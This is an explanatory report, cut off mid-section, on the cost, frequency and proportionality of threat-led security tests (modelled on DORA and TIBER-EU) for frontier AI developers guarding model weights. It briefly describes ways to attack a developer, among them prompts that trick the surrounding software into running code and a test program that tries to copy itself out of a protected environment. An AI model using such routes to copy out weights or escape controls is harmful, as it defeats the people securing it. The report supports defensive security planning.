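# Threat-led security testing of frontier AI developers: cost, frequency and proportionality

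## What is a threat-led security test, and which AI developers are in question?

A threat-led security test is a simulated attack in which hired specialists, called the red team, spend several months trying to break into an organisation's live systems using the methods of the adversaries most likely to target it. Only a few people inside the organisation know about the test. The organisation's own security staff, called the blue team, are not told and have to detect and stop the attack. Financial regulators developed the practice for banks, exchanges and payment systems, and EU law calls it threat-led penetration testing (TLPT).

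Most security testing is narrower and cheaper than a threat-led test. In a vulnerability scan, software probes an organisation's machines and compares the results with a list of known flaws, such as an outdated program or an insecure setting. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US non-profit research organisation RAND, cites scan data showing known weaknesses on about 40 per cent of websites. But a scan doesn't show how far an intruder would get by exploiting a weakness.

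In an ordinary penetration test, a person attacks one system or application, often in a test environment, and tries to list its weaknesses as completely as possible. Deloitte's *Is Threat-Led Penetration Testing the new penetration testing?* (the consultancy sells threat-led tests, but the contrast is fair) describes a red team that instead looks for a single workable route to a goal, as a real intruder would. This route, called the attack path, might run from a phone call to the help desk, through a reused password, to a forgotten server. None of the three would necessarily stand out in a list of flaws. The red team also has to stay hidden, so it moves slowly, and the blue team's failure to notice it is as much a finding as the break-in.

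The UK's scheme for such tests is CBEST, which the Bank of England set up and the country's financial regulators use in supervising banks and market infrastructures (Bank of England, *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, 2024). TIBER-EU is the European Central Bank's (ECB's) common rulebook, which national authorities can adopt and adapt. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) made such tests a legal duty for the financial firms that their authorities select. Its Article 26, reproduced in Advisera's *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT*, requires those firms to test their live systems at least every three years unless the authority changes the interval. These are financial schemes, though the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) lets authorities use the method in other sectors.

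### One test from start to finish

Under the ECB's rulebook, a test begins when the test authority, the public body that orders and supervises it, notifies the firm in writing. The firm then has at most six months to prepare. It appoints a control team, the small group who know about the test. Some members are at the top of the firm's chain for escalating security alarms, so they can step in before a colleague reports the simulated attack to the police. Everyone involved refers to the firm by a code name.

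Next, the control team scopes the test. It lists the firm's critical functions (ten at most, as a rule of thumb) and the systems that support each one. For every system it sets at least one "flag", an objective that the red team must reach, such as copying a protected file or gaining the power to alter a payment record. The firm's board approves the list and the authority validates it. The control team also hires a threat intelligence provider, which must be external, and a red team, which usually is.

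The intelligence provider then spends about four to six weeks studying the firm as an attacker would. It looks for leaked passwords, lookalike web domains and employees who post too much about their work, and it works out which hostile groups have a motive and how they operate. It drafts scenarios from these findings, and the control team picks at least three, which together must cover attacks on the availability of a service, the integrity of data and the confidentiality of information. One scenario may involve methods that nobody has yet seen in use.

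After two or three weeks of planning, the red team attacks for at least twelve weeks. It must get in, move through the network, act on the target and get out, and it meets the control team and the authority's test manager every week. If it gets stuck, the control team can give it a "leg-up", such as an account on the internal network, provided the test manager agrees. The leg-up stands in for what a patient criminal would have obtained anyway, because a real attacker may have months to prepare and is willing to break the law, whereas the red team works to a deadline. A leg-up cannot give direct access to the flag or switch off security controls.

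Once the attack is over, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The red team has four weeks to write its report, and the blue team checks it against its own logs. The two teams then replay the attack step by step and, in a further session called purple teaming, work through what the red team might have done next. All this must happen within ten weeks. After the authority has assessed the reports, the firm has eight more weeks to deliver a summary and a repair plan, which sets out each weakness, its root cause, the remedy and who is responsible for it.

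Finally, the authority issues an attestation, a signed confirmation that the test followed the rules. It doesn't certify that the firm is secure. The ECB insists there is no pass or fail, and describes the tests as snapshots. For a firm that uses all the time allowed, these periods add up to about fourteen or fifteen months, even with the attack at its minimum length and without counting the authority's reading time.

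### What an AI developer has to protect

The EU's definition of a critical function in finance focuses mainly on disruption, such as payments stopping or a firm becoming unable to meet its obligations. A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its larger worry is theft, because its chief asset is the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer.

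RAND singles out the weights largely because a thief who steals them avoids the cost of training the model. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now older models. To use the finished weights, the thief needs only computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words), and knowledge of the model's architecture, which the weights themselves may reveal.

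An AI developer cannot recall stolen model weights, whereas a bank can cancel a card, reverse some payments and restore a database from backup. Weights are a file, and every copy works as well as the original. The developer can ban suspicious customers, monitor queries or withdraw a model from sale, but these measures work only on servers it controls. Training a better model doesn't help either, since the thief still has the old one. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The press reports it cites concern Meta and the French company Mistral.

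The weights of a frontier model fill terabytes, so stealing them means moving a lot of data, which monitoring has some chance of catching. A developer's unpublished methods lack this protection. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's work on weights to these methods, and points out that someone can pass on a valuable one in a conversation. The methods are also worth stealing, because better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. For a test, though, the weights are the more natural target. A red team can prove that it reached the weight store by copying out a dummy file, and there is no obvious equivalent for what a researcher might accidentally reveal in conversation at a conference.

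### How strong an attacker, how strong a defence

A developer that can keep out an amateur hacker may be unable to keep out an intelligence agency, so any test needs to specify the attacker. RAND grades attackers by operational capacity (OC), with each level describing one operation against one target.

| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
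| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy openings |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders, who have less money but more access |
| OC4 | 100 people with mixed skills, including spying and physical entry, one year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
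| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, on their highest priorities |

The budgets somewhat understate an attacker's resources at the top two levels, because they leave out what the state already owns. An agency that has spent decades building access to communications networks doesn't pay for it again with each new target. RAND estimates that the leading states can run OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while OC5 covers only a handful of operations.

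RAND's security levels, SL1 to SL5, match this scale. A system at SL3 can probably stop OC3 attackers, and one at SL4 can probably stop most OC4 operations. RAND defines SL5 more cautiously, as a system that could plausibly be claimed to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND said that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies.

Each level has a list of measures, which from SL2 upwards includes attacking one's own defences. SL3 calls for an elite outside red team that has access to the system's design and code and also acts as a disloyal employee. At SL4, the testers need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies, and they try to smuggle the weights out.

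RAND based these levels on interviews with about thirty experts, who largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others thought no defence would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Given this disagreement, attempting the theft looks like one of the better ways to find out how well a developer's defences work, but a red team can't use every method a real attacker could. RAND lists bribery and extortion among the ways to steal weights, and the ECB wants contracts with red teams to rule out bribing, threatening or blackmailing staff. If a red team gets nowhere in twelve weeks, that is therefore some evidence about the developer's chances against OC3, but much weaker evidence about its chances against OC5.

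### Which companies

In late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (through Google DeepMind) would meet almost any sensible definition of a frontier developer, and Meta and xAI would meet most. Whether other companies count depends on the criterion. Any count is approximate, because developers often don't disclose their training compute (the total number of calculations used to train a model) and outsiders have to estimate it.

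Selecting developers by capability gives the shortest list. RAND defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models at the time of its development. Under a strict reading, only the first three companies qualify, and perhaps fewer in a month when one of them is well ahead. Allowing a lag of several months adds Meta, xAI and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, for a total of eight or more.

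Training compute is easier to write into law. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, which California set in 2025, would probably include the same five companies plus some Chinese ones. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ would probably include a dozen or more, with Mistral, Amazon and Nvidia among the likely additions.

A revenue threshold does not work on its own, because any large supermarket chain would meet it. As a second condition, California's threshold of $500 million a year exempts small start-ups and still covers the five leading US companies. It would also exempt a laboratory that had trained a very dangerous model but not yet sold anything, which is a problem if the concern is theft.

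There are two more reasons to shorten the longer lists. First, RAND notes that guarding particular copies of a model's weights has no value once the developer has published them. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Mistral have published the weights of many of their models, so a test built around weight theft would protect only the weights they have not published. Second, a Western test authority has no practical way to order a covert attack on live systems in China. A regulator in the United States could realistically cover three to five companies, or perhaps ten with a low compute threshold.

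### Testing the company and testing the model

AI developers already do a lot of what they call red teaming, but most of it tests how a model behaves when people can reach it only through the official service. The testers act as users and try to get the model to help with a weapon, write malicious software or deceive someone. In a threat-led test, the red team instead attacks the networks, offices and staff of the company that holds the model. A model that refuses every dangerous request could still be stored on a badly guarded server. Its refusals would offer little protection after a theft, because whoever has the weights can retrain the model to drop them.

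The two overlap in places. RAND's list of ways to steal weights includes writing prompts that trick the surrounding software into running an attacker's code, and reconstructing a model from its answers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that a developer's internal AI assistants may reveal restricted information to employees without clearance. A red team attacking a frontier developer might well begin by prompting the model.

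Whether the financial practice suits these few companies depends on cost, frequency and proportionality. A bank's test costs hundreds of thousands, and a red team that could credibly imitate a state may cost far more. Testing every three years may be too infrequent for a company that replaces its main product several times in that period. A proportionate measure must serve its aim, go no further than necessary and impose no more burden than the aim justifies. That standard is hard to meet for a regime with its own authority and rulebook that might cover only five companies.

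## What does a threat-led test cost a financial firm?

Published prices for a threat-led test of a financial firm range from €100,000 to €500,000. Most come from companies that sell the tests or help firms prepare for them, and these companies rarely say exactly what the price covers. For a large bank with a full red team working for the twelve-week minimum, €300,000 to €500,000 is a fair estimate, including the time of the bank's own staff but not the cost of fixing the weaknesses found.

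### Who gives which price

*The CISO's guide to Threat-Led Penetration Testing*, written for chief information security officers (CISOs), gives the lowest figure, a typical cost of €100,000 to €150,000 for a process of about nine months. Securify, the Dutch company behind the guide, has carried out simulated attacks for over a decade and should know what customers pay. But the figure appears in a short summary for board members, with no indication of whether it includes the cost of threat intelligence or the customer's own staff.

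*DORA Threat-Led Penetration Testing* (Few-Wiegratz, 2026), written for SureCloud, which sells DORA compliance tools, gives a higher price of £200,000 or more, compared with £10,000 to £50,000 for most ordinary penetration tests. Its breakdown starts lower, at £150,000, and runs to £310,000 and above, or about €170,000 to €360,000 at an assumed €1.15 to the pound.

*RTS on TLPT*, a page on the anonymous website DORA Penetration Testing, recommends that firms budget €150,000 to €400,000. The page gives no basis for this range, so it deserves little weight on its own.

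EU officials drafting DORA in 2020 used a higher range of €250,000 to €500,000 per test, depending on scope, and attributed it to firms that had answered a public consultation. But in their summary of the replies, they credited the range to a single respondent, which also put a security test at a non-financial firm at €30,000 to €50,000. The official figure may therefore be one company's estimate, and no better as evidence than a vendor's website. It is also six years old.

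To get a total cost, the drafters assumed that about 1 per cent of the EU's 21,000 or so financial firms were significant enough to need a threat-led test, and that half of these already had one. They estimated that testing each of the remaining 100 or so firms once would cost €25 million to €50 million in total.

DORA's drafters cite an estimate that a threat-led test costs 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of a firm's total technology budget. They credit it to the ESAs, the EU's agencies for banking, insurance and securities markets, which told the European Commission in the *Joint Advice of the European Supervisory Authorities* (2019) that such tests take substantial time and resources. For a firm that spends €170 million a year on technology, the estimate gives €170,000 to €510,000, which fits the other figures well. For the largest banks, it is implausibly high. The drafters put the combined technology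 budget of the EU's six biggest banks at about €24 billion a year, an average of €4 billion each, so a test would cost €4 million to €12 million, far more than any published price. The cost of a test evidently grows much more slowly than the firm, so it takes a larger share of a smaller firm's budget.

When the ESAs (2023) consulted on the detailed rules for DORA's tests, they said they had too little information for a full cost-benefit analysis, promised a deeper one later and asked firms for data. Their final report of July 2024 still gave no figure for the cost of a test.

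### What the quotes leave out

Few-Wiegratz puts the outside fees at £30,000 to £60,000 for threat intelligence and £120,000 to £250,000 or more for the red team, so the red team accounts for about four-fifths of these fees. The firm also pays for preparation, closure, its own staff and repairs.

Staff time is the most predictable of these extras. Yogosha, a French company that sells security testing, says that someone has to choose the providers, agree the content of the test with the authority and write up the results, and that the CISO and the operational teams have to take part, but it gives no figures. The total depends on how long the process lasts. Few-Wiegratz estimates about six months, Securify nine, and DORA Penetration Testing nine to twelve, while the ECB's deadlines allow fourteen or fifteen. Six months looks optimistic, because Few-Wiegratz allots about two months to the entire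 preparation phase yet advises firms to set aside eight to twelve weeks for hiring the providers alone.

The blue team's time is especially easy to overlook, because budgeting for it openly would reveal the test. Its analysts may spend days chasing a simulated intruder, putting off their ordinary work, and the replay afterwards takes more of their time.

The cost of disruption is harder to estimate. The red team works on live systems and could slow or break a service that customers rely on. In the consultation before DORA, some firms warned that tests led by regulators, or carried out by testers they didn't know, could expose them to undue risk. The red team's contract has to address this risk, and DORA Penetration Testing says that auditors will check for professional indemnity insurance, which pays for damage the testers cause. No vendor includes the cost of an outage in its quote. That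 cost is presumably zero in most tests, but in a bad one it could exceed all the other costs combined.

Repairs can also cost more than the test. Few-Wiegratz says only that repair costs vary and can be substantial. One operator of financial market infrastructure told the EU consultation that it expected to spend around €100 million upgrading its old systems. No threat-led test had prompted the upgrade, but a red team can easily recommend replacing an old system.

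Whether the cost of a test should include repairs is debatable. The weakness existed before the red team found it, and fixing it buys the firm better security. Counting repairs would also make a test that found nothing look cheapest. The firm still has to budget for repairs, however, because the authority expects a repair plan within weeks. It therefore makes sense to report repair costs separately and exclude them when comparing the prices of tests.

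A test also costs the public authority money, which a vendor's quote leaves out. For illustration, if the authority's test manager spent one day a week on a test for fourteen months, that would be about sixty working days. The Dutch central bank also writes a general report on threats to the financial sector, which intelligence providers receive as a starting point, according to Securify. Dutch firms may therefore pay a little less for intelligence.

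Vendors also encourage firms to buy further tests in preparation. Securify suggests targeted tests in the years beforehand, and DORA Penetration Testing suggests a readiness assessment. Yogosha, which sells bug bounties, warns that a full rehearsal would cost about as much as the real test. It recommends a bug bounty instead, in which the firm pays independent researchers for each flaw they report. This advice serves the vendors' interests, but some preparation makes sense because a red team is an expensive way to find simple flaws, such as a missing software update on a server.

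### A worked example

The illustrative example below assumes that three testers work full time for the twelve-week minimum, that every outside specialist costs €1,500 a day and that the firm's own staff cost €800 a day. "Management" means the providers' work running the project.

| Item | Working days | Daily rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | 180 | €1,500 | €270,000 |
| Threat intelligence | 30 | €1,500 | €45,000 |
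| Management | 20 | €1,500 | €30,000 |
| **Outside fees** | **230** | | **€345,000** |
| Firm's own staff | 120 | €800 | €96,000 |
| **Total** | **350** | | **€441,000** |

The outside fees are near the top of Few-Wiegratz's range, and the total is in the upper half of the EU's 2020 range. The example leaves out disruption, repairs and the authority's time.

The allowance for the firm's own staff is probably too low for a large bank. Spread over fourteen months, 120 days is two days a week for the control team, the lawyers, the purchasing department and the blue team combined. If they needed 300 days, their cost would rise to €240,000 and the total to €585,000.

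Securify's prices look very low by comparison. At €1,500 a day, €150,000 buys 100 days of specialist work. After 30 days of intelligence and 20 of management, 50 days remain for the attack, which is less than one full-time tester would work in twelve weeks. At the bottom of Securify's range, €100,000, only 17 days remain. To fit all 230 days into €150,000, the providers would have to charge about €650 a day.

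A quote this low may have an innocent explanation. The ECB sets its minimum in calendar weeks, and the testers may work for other clients during that time, for example while they wait for somebody to open a deceptive email. The quote may also cover only the attack, in which case 100 days would be enough for one or two people to work throughout. A low price doesn't prove that a test is poor, but a buyer should ask how many days of attack it pays for.

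The largest banks can easily afford even the higher figures. According to press reports that DORA's drafters collected, four of the biggest EU banks planned to spend a combined €1.1 billion or so a year on cyber security. A cost of €441,000 is less than 0.2 per cent of the average bank's share, €275 million.

### What moves the price

Scope affects the cost most, because every extra function or scenario takes testers' time. If the example covers the minimum of three scenarios and they take equal effort, each uses 60 person-days of the red team's time. A fourth scenario of the same size would then add €90,000. Extending the attack by a week with the same three testers would add €22,500.

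A firm can also save money by giving the red team a "leg-up" so that the attack begins inside the network, since getting in unnoticed can take weeks. However, the test then doesn't show whether an outsider could have got in. Securify says that budget is one consideration in this decision, along with what the firm wants to learn.

Outsourced systems add legal work and delay. If a critical function runs on another company's servers, the red team may have to attack those servers too, and the firm's contract must allow this. Few-Wiegratz warns that renegotiating access with a large supplier can take a long time. Some cloud companies may have results from their own threat-led tests, which DORA allows a firm to use under certain conditions, so the supplier would not need a separate test for every bank it serves.

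For a firm active in several countries, the number of tests can affect the total cost more than the price of each test. DORA's drafters estimated that without common rules, such a firm could face two to five similar tests in different member states. If all of those states accepted a single test, the firm would save between €250,000 (one fewer test at the lower price) and €2 million (four fewer at the higher price). DORA allows one test to count in several countries, but DORA Penetration Testing notes that the authorities must agree to this before the test begins.

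The shortage of qualified testers is harder to quantify. According to ECB procurement guidelines quoted by Yogosha, each red team member should have at least two years of red-teaming experience, and the team should cover skills from writing attack software to entering buildings. Providers must also run background checks on every member. An ordinary penetration testing company may not have enough people who meet these requirements.

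Few additional testers would be needed. Testing 100 more firms every three years, at 180 tester-days each, would take 6,000 days a year, or fewer than thirty full-time testers. A shortage of testers could still raise prices if many firms were ordered to test in the same year, or if the scenarios required rarer skills. Imitating a state's intelligence service would certainly require rarer skills and cost more.

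### What the tests find

A €441,000 test is worth the money only if it leads to changes, so its findings matter as much as its price. PwC Luxembourg's *Threat-Led Penetration Testing* describes problems that recur across European tests. Monitoring doesn't cover the whole network, and records of activity are spread over several systems. Staff are unsure when to escalate an alarm, and information travels slowly between technical teams and decision-makers.

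PwC, a consultancy with its own red team, doesn't say how many firms had each problem or how often the attackers reached their target. It adds that such findings don't necessarily reflect weaknesses in security controls. That seems generous to its clients, since an intruder can do a lot of damage in an unmonitored network.

The list does help to show what the extra money buys. A simulated attack on an unsuspecting team is one of the few ways to discover that an analyst noticed an attack and then waited two days for a manager to call back. A vulnerability scan won't reveal this, and an interview might not either, because the manager probably believes that the procedure works. But a competent reviewer could often find scattered records and gaps in monitoring for the price of an ordinary penetration test.

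The ESAs also called threat-led tests "immensely effective" at raising awareness on company boards, because the red team goes after the firm's most valuable assets and directors can see what a real attacker would have taken. This is plausible, and it matters because boards have to fund the repairs. But it was the agencies' judgement, and they gave no data on what boards did after the tests.

Most respondents to the EU consultation agreed that tests could make firms more resilient if the firms acted on the results, but most also wanted the advanced tests to remain voluntary. Some, including public authorities, argued that firms could be resilient without such tests and that only significant firms should have to pay for them.

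The official estimate of DORA's benefits doesn't settle the disagreement. DORA's drafters put the cost of cyber incidents to the EU's financial sector at $2 billion to $27 billion a year and assumed that the new law would reduce it by 10 per cent. They called the 10 per cent figure conservative but had not measured it. The estimate also covers all of DORA, including its rules on risk management, incident reporting and suppliers, so it doesn't show the benefit of the tests alone.

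A test's break-even point is easier to work out. Press reports put the cost of the data breach at the US bank Capital One at about $150 million, and the loss from an attack on Banco de Chile at about $10 million. Assuming one euro equals one dollar, a €441,000 test would break even if it cut the chance of a loss like Capital One's by about 0.3 percentage points, or the chance of one like Banco de Chile's by about 4.4 points. The first reduction seems well within reach for a test that finds a workable route to customer data and leads the bank to close it. The second is much harder to achieve, and PwC's list of recurring problems can't show whether a typical test does so, because it gives no counts.

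## What would it cost to test an AI developer against a state attacker?

A test that imitated a state's attack on a frontier developer would probably cost several million dollars, compared with a few hundred thousand for testing a bank. Even at that price, the red team would do far less work than a state would put into a real operation.

### The attacker's budget and the tester's

The bank's test in the worked example cost €441,000, about half a million dollars. On RAND's scale, that is half the maximum budget for a criminal syndicate's operation (OC3), a twentieth of the maximum for a state's standard operation (OC4) and a two-thousandth of the maximum for a state's top-priority operation (OC5).

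Comparing budgets overstates how closely a test matches a state operation, because the same money buys less time from consultants than from a state's staff. An OC4 operation's $10 million budget comes to $400 per person per day when spread over its 100 people and 250 working days, and the state may pay some of their salaries from other funds. The table below therefore compares working time, with each person-day priced at $2,000, an assumed rate for testers with rare skills. RAND gives no exact length for OC3 and OC5 operations, so the table uses assumed lengths of four months and three years respectively.

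| Operation | People | Length | Person-days | Cost at $2,000 a day | Maximum budget in RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's red team | 3 | 12 weeks | 180 | $360,000 | – |
| OC3 | 10 | 4 months | 850 | $1.7 million | $1 million |
| OC4 | 100 | 1 year | 25,000 | $50 million | $10 million |
| OC5 | 1,000 | 3 years | 750,000 | $1.5 billion | $1 billion |

The bank's red team does about a fifth of the work of an OC3 operation, less than 1 per cent of the work of an OC4 operation, and about 1/4,000 of the work of an OC5 operation.

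A state also starts with tools that a red team would have to buy or build. The most valuable are zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what it might cost to obtain a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. At that price, buying one would cost a red team about as much as a bank pays for its entire test.

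### What a failed attack proves

This gap is the basis of an objection to testing against states at all. A defence that stops three people for twelve weeks may not stop 100 people for a year, because the larger team can try more routes, use better tools and wait for an employee to make a mistake. If the red team fails, the developer learns only that a small attack failed, and could easily take false comfort from the result.

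If a red team fails to reach a developer's model weights, that may be only weak evidence that the weights are secure. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its defences would fail against an OC4 operation. It hires a red team that would find a way to the weights in 30 per cent of the cases where such an operation would succeed, and in no others. If the team finds nothing, the developer should lower its estimate only from 50 to 41 per cent. If the team would instead succeed in 90 per cent of those cases, finding nothing should lower the estimate to 9 per cent.

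A state can also make repeated attempts. RAND rates what attackers can do in a single operation, and notes that the chance of at least one success is higher across many. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would have about a 40 per cent chance of at least one success.

However, the objection applies only to tests that fail to reach the target. If a small team reaches the weights without help, a state presumably could too, and the developer has learned this cheaply. An assessment by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, shows how far a team can get without exotic tools.

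In 2023 CISA spent about eight months testing a large federal civilian agency without warning the agency's defenders. For roughly the first five months, CISA's red team imitated a state's hackers. The team first got in through a web server with a known flaw that the agency had left unpatched for three months. This gave the team control of one part of the network, but it lacked the passwords to move into the part that ran Windows.

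The team got into the Windows network by sending deceptive emails to staff who regularly dealt with the public, one of whom triggered the malicious program. On a shared drive, the team found a password file left by a former employee, including some passwords that nobody had changed for more than eight years. The team eventually took over the whole Windows network and, from there, reached a machine in another organisation. The defenders noticed none of this, even when a bug in one of the team's programs generated 8 gigabytes of traffic in an afternoon. At 8 gigabytes a day, an intruder would need 125 days to copy a one-terabyte model.

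The red team spent the last three months helping the defenders improve their detection. A frontier developer would hopefully install updates faster than this agency did. But better basic security leaves fewer cheap ways in, so the red team's limited budget matters more.

### Giving the testers a head start

The usual reply to the objection is that a red team doesn't have to pay for every stage of a state's attack. The developer can give it an employee's password, an account on an internal server or the access that a zero-day would have provided. Banks already do this on a small scale when they give a red team a "leg-up". The case for giving access is stronger when the test simulates a state attacker, because a developer should assume that an agency with a year to try will get in somewhere.

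Giving the red team a head start can save months of work and the price of a zero-day, and lets the team concentrate on the defences around the weights. RAND takes this furthest at SL4, where one test starts on the server that holds the weights and the testers look for ways to get data out. In another, a program inside the protected environment repeatedly tries to copy itself and contact a machine on the internet. The ECB's rules for banks would conflict with this approach if the flag, or target, were reaching the server, because a head start (a "leg-up") must not give direct access to the flag. For an AI developer, the flag would have to be getting a dummy file out of the building.

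Some of these tests can produce evidence that doesn't depend much on the attacker's budget. RAND's SL4 design uses hardware, such as cables with limited capacity, to cap the data leaving the weight store at perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a full copy would take twenty years. A tester on the server can check in a day whether the cap works, and it limits anyone using the cables, whatever their budget. But RAND advises developers to assume that a thief could need only a tenth of the data, which would take two years, or even less. A state might also bypass the cables, for instance by having someone carry out a disk.

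The head start leaves the skipped stages untested. If the developer hands over a password, it doesn't find out how hard the password would have been to steal or whether its staff would have noticed the theft. The test shows only whether an attacker who already has this access could reach the weights. To judge the overall risk, the developer also needs an estimate of how likely a state is to obtain the access, which has to come from intelligence.

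The test may also start in the wrong place, because the people who choose the starting point know their own network and may overlook the supplier or building contractor that a state would use. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, and its experts rated eight as probably feasible only for OC4 or OC5 attackers. RAND also assumes that states have methods nobody outside knows about, and no test can simulate a method its designers haven't thought of. An eight-month test also can't show whether the defenders would notice an intruder who stays quiet for two years.

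Testing every defence separately uses up some of the money saved. From SL3 upwards, RAND wants independent layers of security, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. It wants two layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Testers have to attack each layer on its own, and if one fails, the whole system counts as having failed. Tests of a developer aiming for SL4 would therefore need at least four starting points.

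### What commercial red teams can imitate

Companies can generally buy red teaming that imitates criminal groups (OC3) and some state hackers (OC4), though it is often expensive, according to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). No commercial service can fully imitate an OC5 operation.

Gekker and colleagues want the field to write specifications for elite red teaming, matched to different attackers. The OC5 specification would give the red team insider passwords, physical access to buildings, detailed knowledge of the system and network access equivalent to a zero-day. Each specification would also set the person-years of expert work and the operating budget a test needs. Otherwise a developer could hire a small team, forbid the most effective methods and still claim to have passed. Gekker and colleagues also suggest deadlines for repairs, such as two weeks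 for urgent weaknesses and four for serious ones, followed by a retest. They don't say how many person-years would be enough, though that figure affects the price most.

The paper's priorities come from more than twenty leaders and experts in industry, government and civil society. They ranked the specifications second for cost-effectiveness, behind an open collection of security tools and guidance. That ranking is for writing a standard, which is cheap, so it is little help in judging whether a multimillion-dollar test is good value. The specifications didn't make the top ten for importance, although a broader proposal for assessing and auditing AI companies came seventh.

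Three of the authors, including Gekker, work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming to frontier developers and governments, and two of them own shares in it. The paper declares these interests and acknowledges that its recommendations could expand Irregular's market. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop behind the ranking. Independent reviewers checked the paper, knowing about the conflict of interest. One of the shareholders, Dan Lahav, also co-wrote RAND's 2024 report, so the two main sources on elite testing are not fully independent.

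This does not make the paper's account of the market wrong. A company that sells red teaming has little to gain from admitting that no company can fully imitate the strongest states, though the admission helps the case for a new and more expensive product. The ranking deserves more caution because a company that stood to benefit helped design the exercise that produced it.

Government teams might fill part of the gap, since they can draw on secret intelligence about real attackers. They also test organisations outside government. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (2024), for example, describes a test that a critical infrastructure organisation had asked for.

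### An illustrative price

No price has been published for a test of this kind, so any estimate rests on assumptions. This one assumes a red team of ten people, as in an OC3 operation, working for eight months, as in CISA's assessment. That is about 170 working days each, or 1,700 person-days in total. At $2,000 per person-day, the red team would cost about $3.4 million.

This is more than nine times the working time of the bank's red team and twice that of the OC3 operation in the table, but only a fifteenth that of the OC4 operation. Matching the OC4 operation's working time would cost $50 million, and the developer would have trouble finding 100 suitable people. A $3.4 million test therefore thoroughly imitates an attack by a criminal syndicate. The developer can learn something from it about attacks by states only if the testers get a head start.

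The cost is proportional to the number of testers, their daily rate and the number of days they work. Five testers would cost $1.7 million. A daily rate of $3,000, which former intelligence officers might well charge, would raise the cost for ten to $5.1 million. A head start would save nearly $1.3 million if the team would otherwise have spent three of the eight months finding a way in. AI tools that carry out part of the attack could reduce the number of days further.

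The $3.4 million covers only the red team. In the bank's test, threat intelligence and management added about 28 per cent to the red team's fee, and the same proportion here would bring the outside fees to about $4.3 million. Buying one zero-day at $500,000 would raise that to nearly $5 million. The developer would also have to pay for its own staff time, equipment and repairs.

### Several hosts, and more than networks

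A frontier developer rarely owns all the computers that hold its models. Gekker and colleagues describe OpenAI working with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon, to protect models while they run in the cloud. A test of only the developer's own network would miss an attack that started at the cloud company. CISA points out that skilled attackers value routes between organisations, but ordinary assessments rarely cover them because of network ownership, legal agreements and suppliers' secrecy.

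Each cloud company would have to consent to the test, set limits that protected its other customers and tell a few of its own staff. Telling more people would make the test harder to keep secret. If each additional cloud company took 100 tester-days, it would add $200,000 to the cost, excluding legal fees.

Testing the hardware also requires specialists. At SL4 and above, RAND wants hardware, rather than software or general-purpose machines, to enforce the limits at critical points. Someone good at breaking into office networks may not know how to open a chip or read the faint signals a machine gives off. Testers would also need spare equipment to damage. Some physical attacks are cheap, though. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device, and a red team could leave a few around an office.

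The developer's staff are harder to test. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rated spying on and through people as highly feasible for attackers at every level, from amateurs to the strongest states. Researchers also work at home, in shared offices and at conferences, where physical security is weaker. A red team can send them deceptive emails or try to follow them through a door, but it can't properly bribe or threaten them. The nearest substitute may be asking a trusted employee to act as a recruited spy. This would show how much damage a spy could do, but not how many colleagues would accept a bribe.

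Restricting access to the weights helps keep this part of the cost down. Under RAND's SL3 measures, no more than 20 people can copy the weights, and no more than 50 can work with them directly on an isolated network. The red team can focus on those people and whoever manages their accounts, rather than thousands of employees.

### Disturbing a training run

A red team testing an AI developer might interrupt training, just as one testing a bank might interrupt payments. A large training run uses thousands of chips together for weeks or months. For illustration, if 50,000 chips cost $2 an hour each, a one-day stoppage would waste $2.4 million, more than two-thirds of the red team's fee.

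Developers limit such losses by regularly saving the half-trained model as a checkpoint, so after a simple crash they would usually lose hours of work rather than months. Accidental damage to the checkpoints, which Gekker and colleagues note can represent months of computing, would be worse. If a tester's program altered one unnoticed, the developer might later have to check whether everything it had trained since was sound.

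The developer could make the test safer by barring the red team from changing anything on the training machines, or by having it attack a small replica. Neither limit should affect the result much if the aim is to see whether someone can copy the weights. But Gekker and colleagues also want elite tests to look for ways to sabotage a developer's work, which is hard to judge when the testers may only read files. A sensible compromise would be to test for theft on the live system and for sabotage on the replica.

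### Secrets in the testers' hands

A red team that does its job well learns how to steal the developer's model weights. Its report describes the attack step by step, which would save a state months of work, and the state might find it easier to break into the red team's company than into the developer's.

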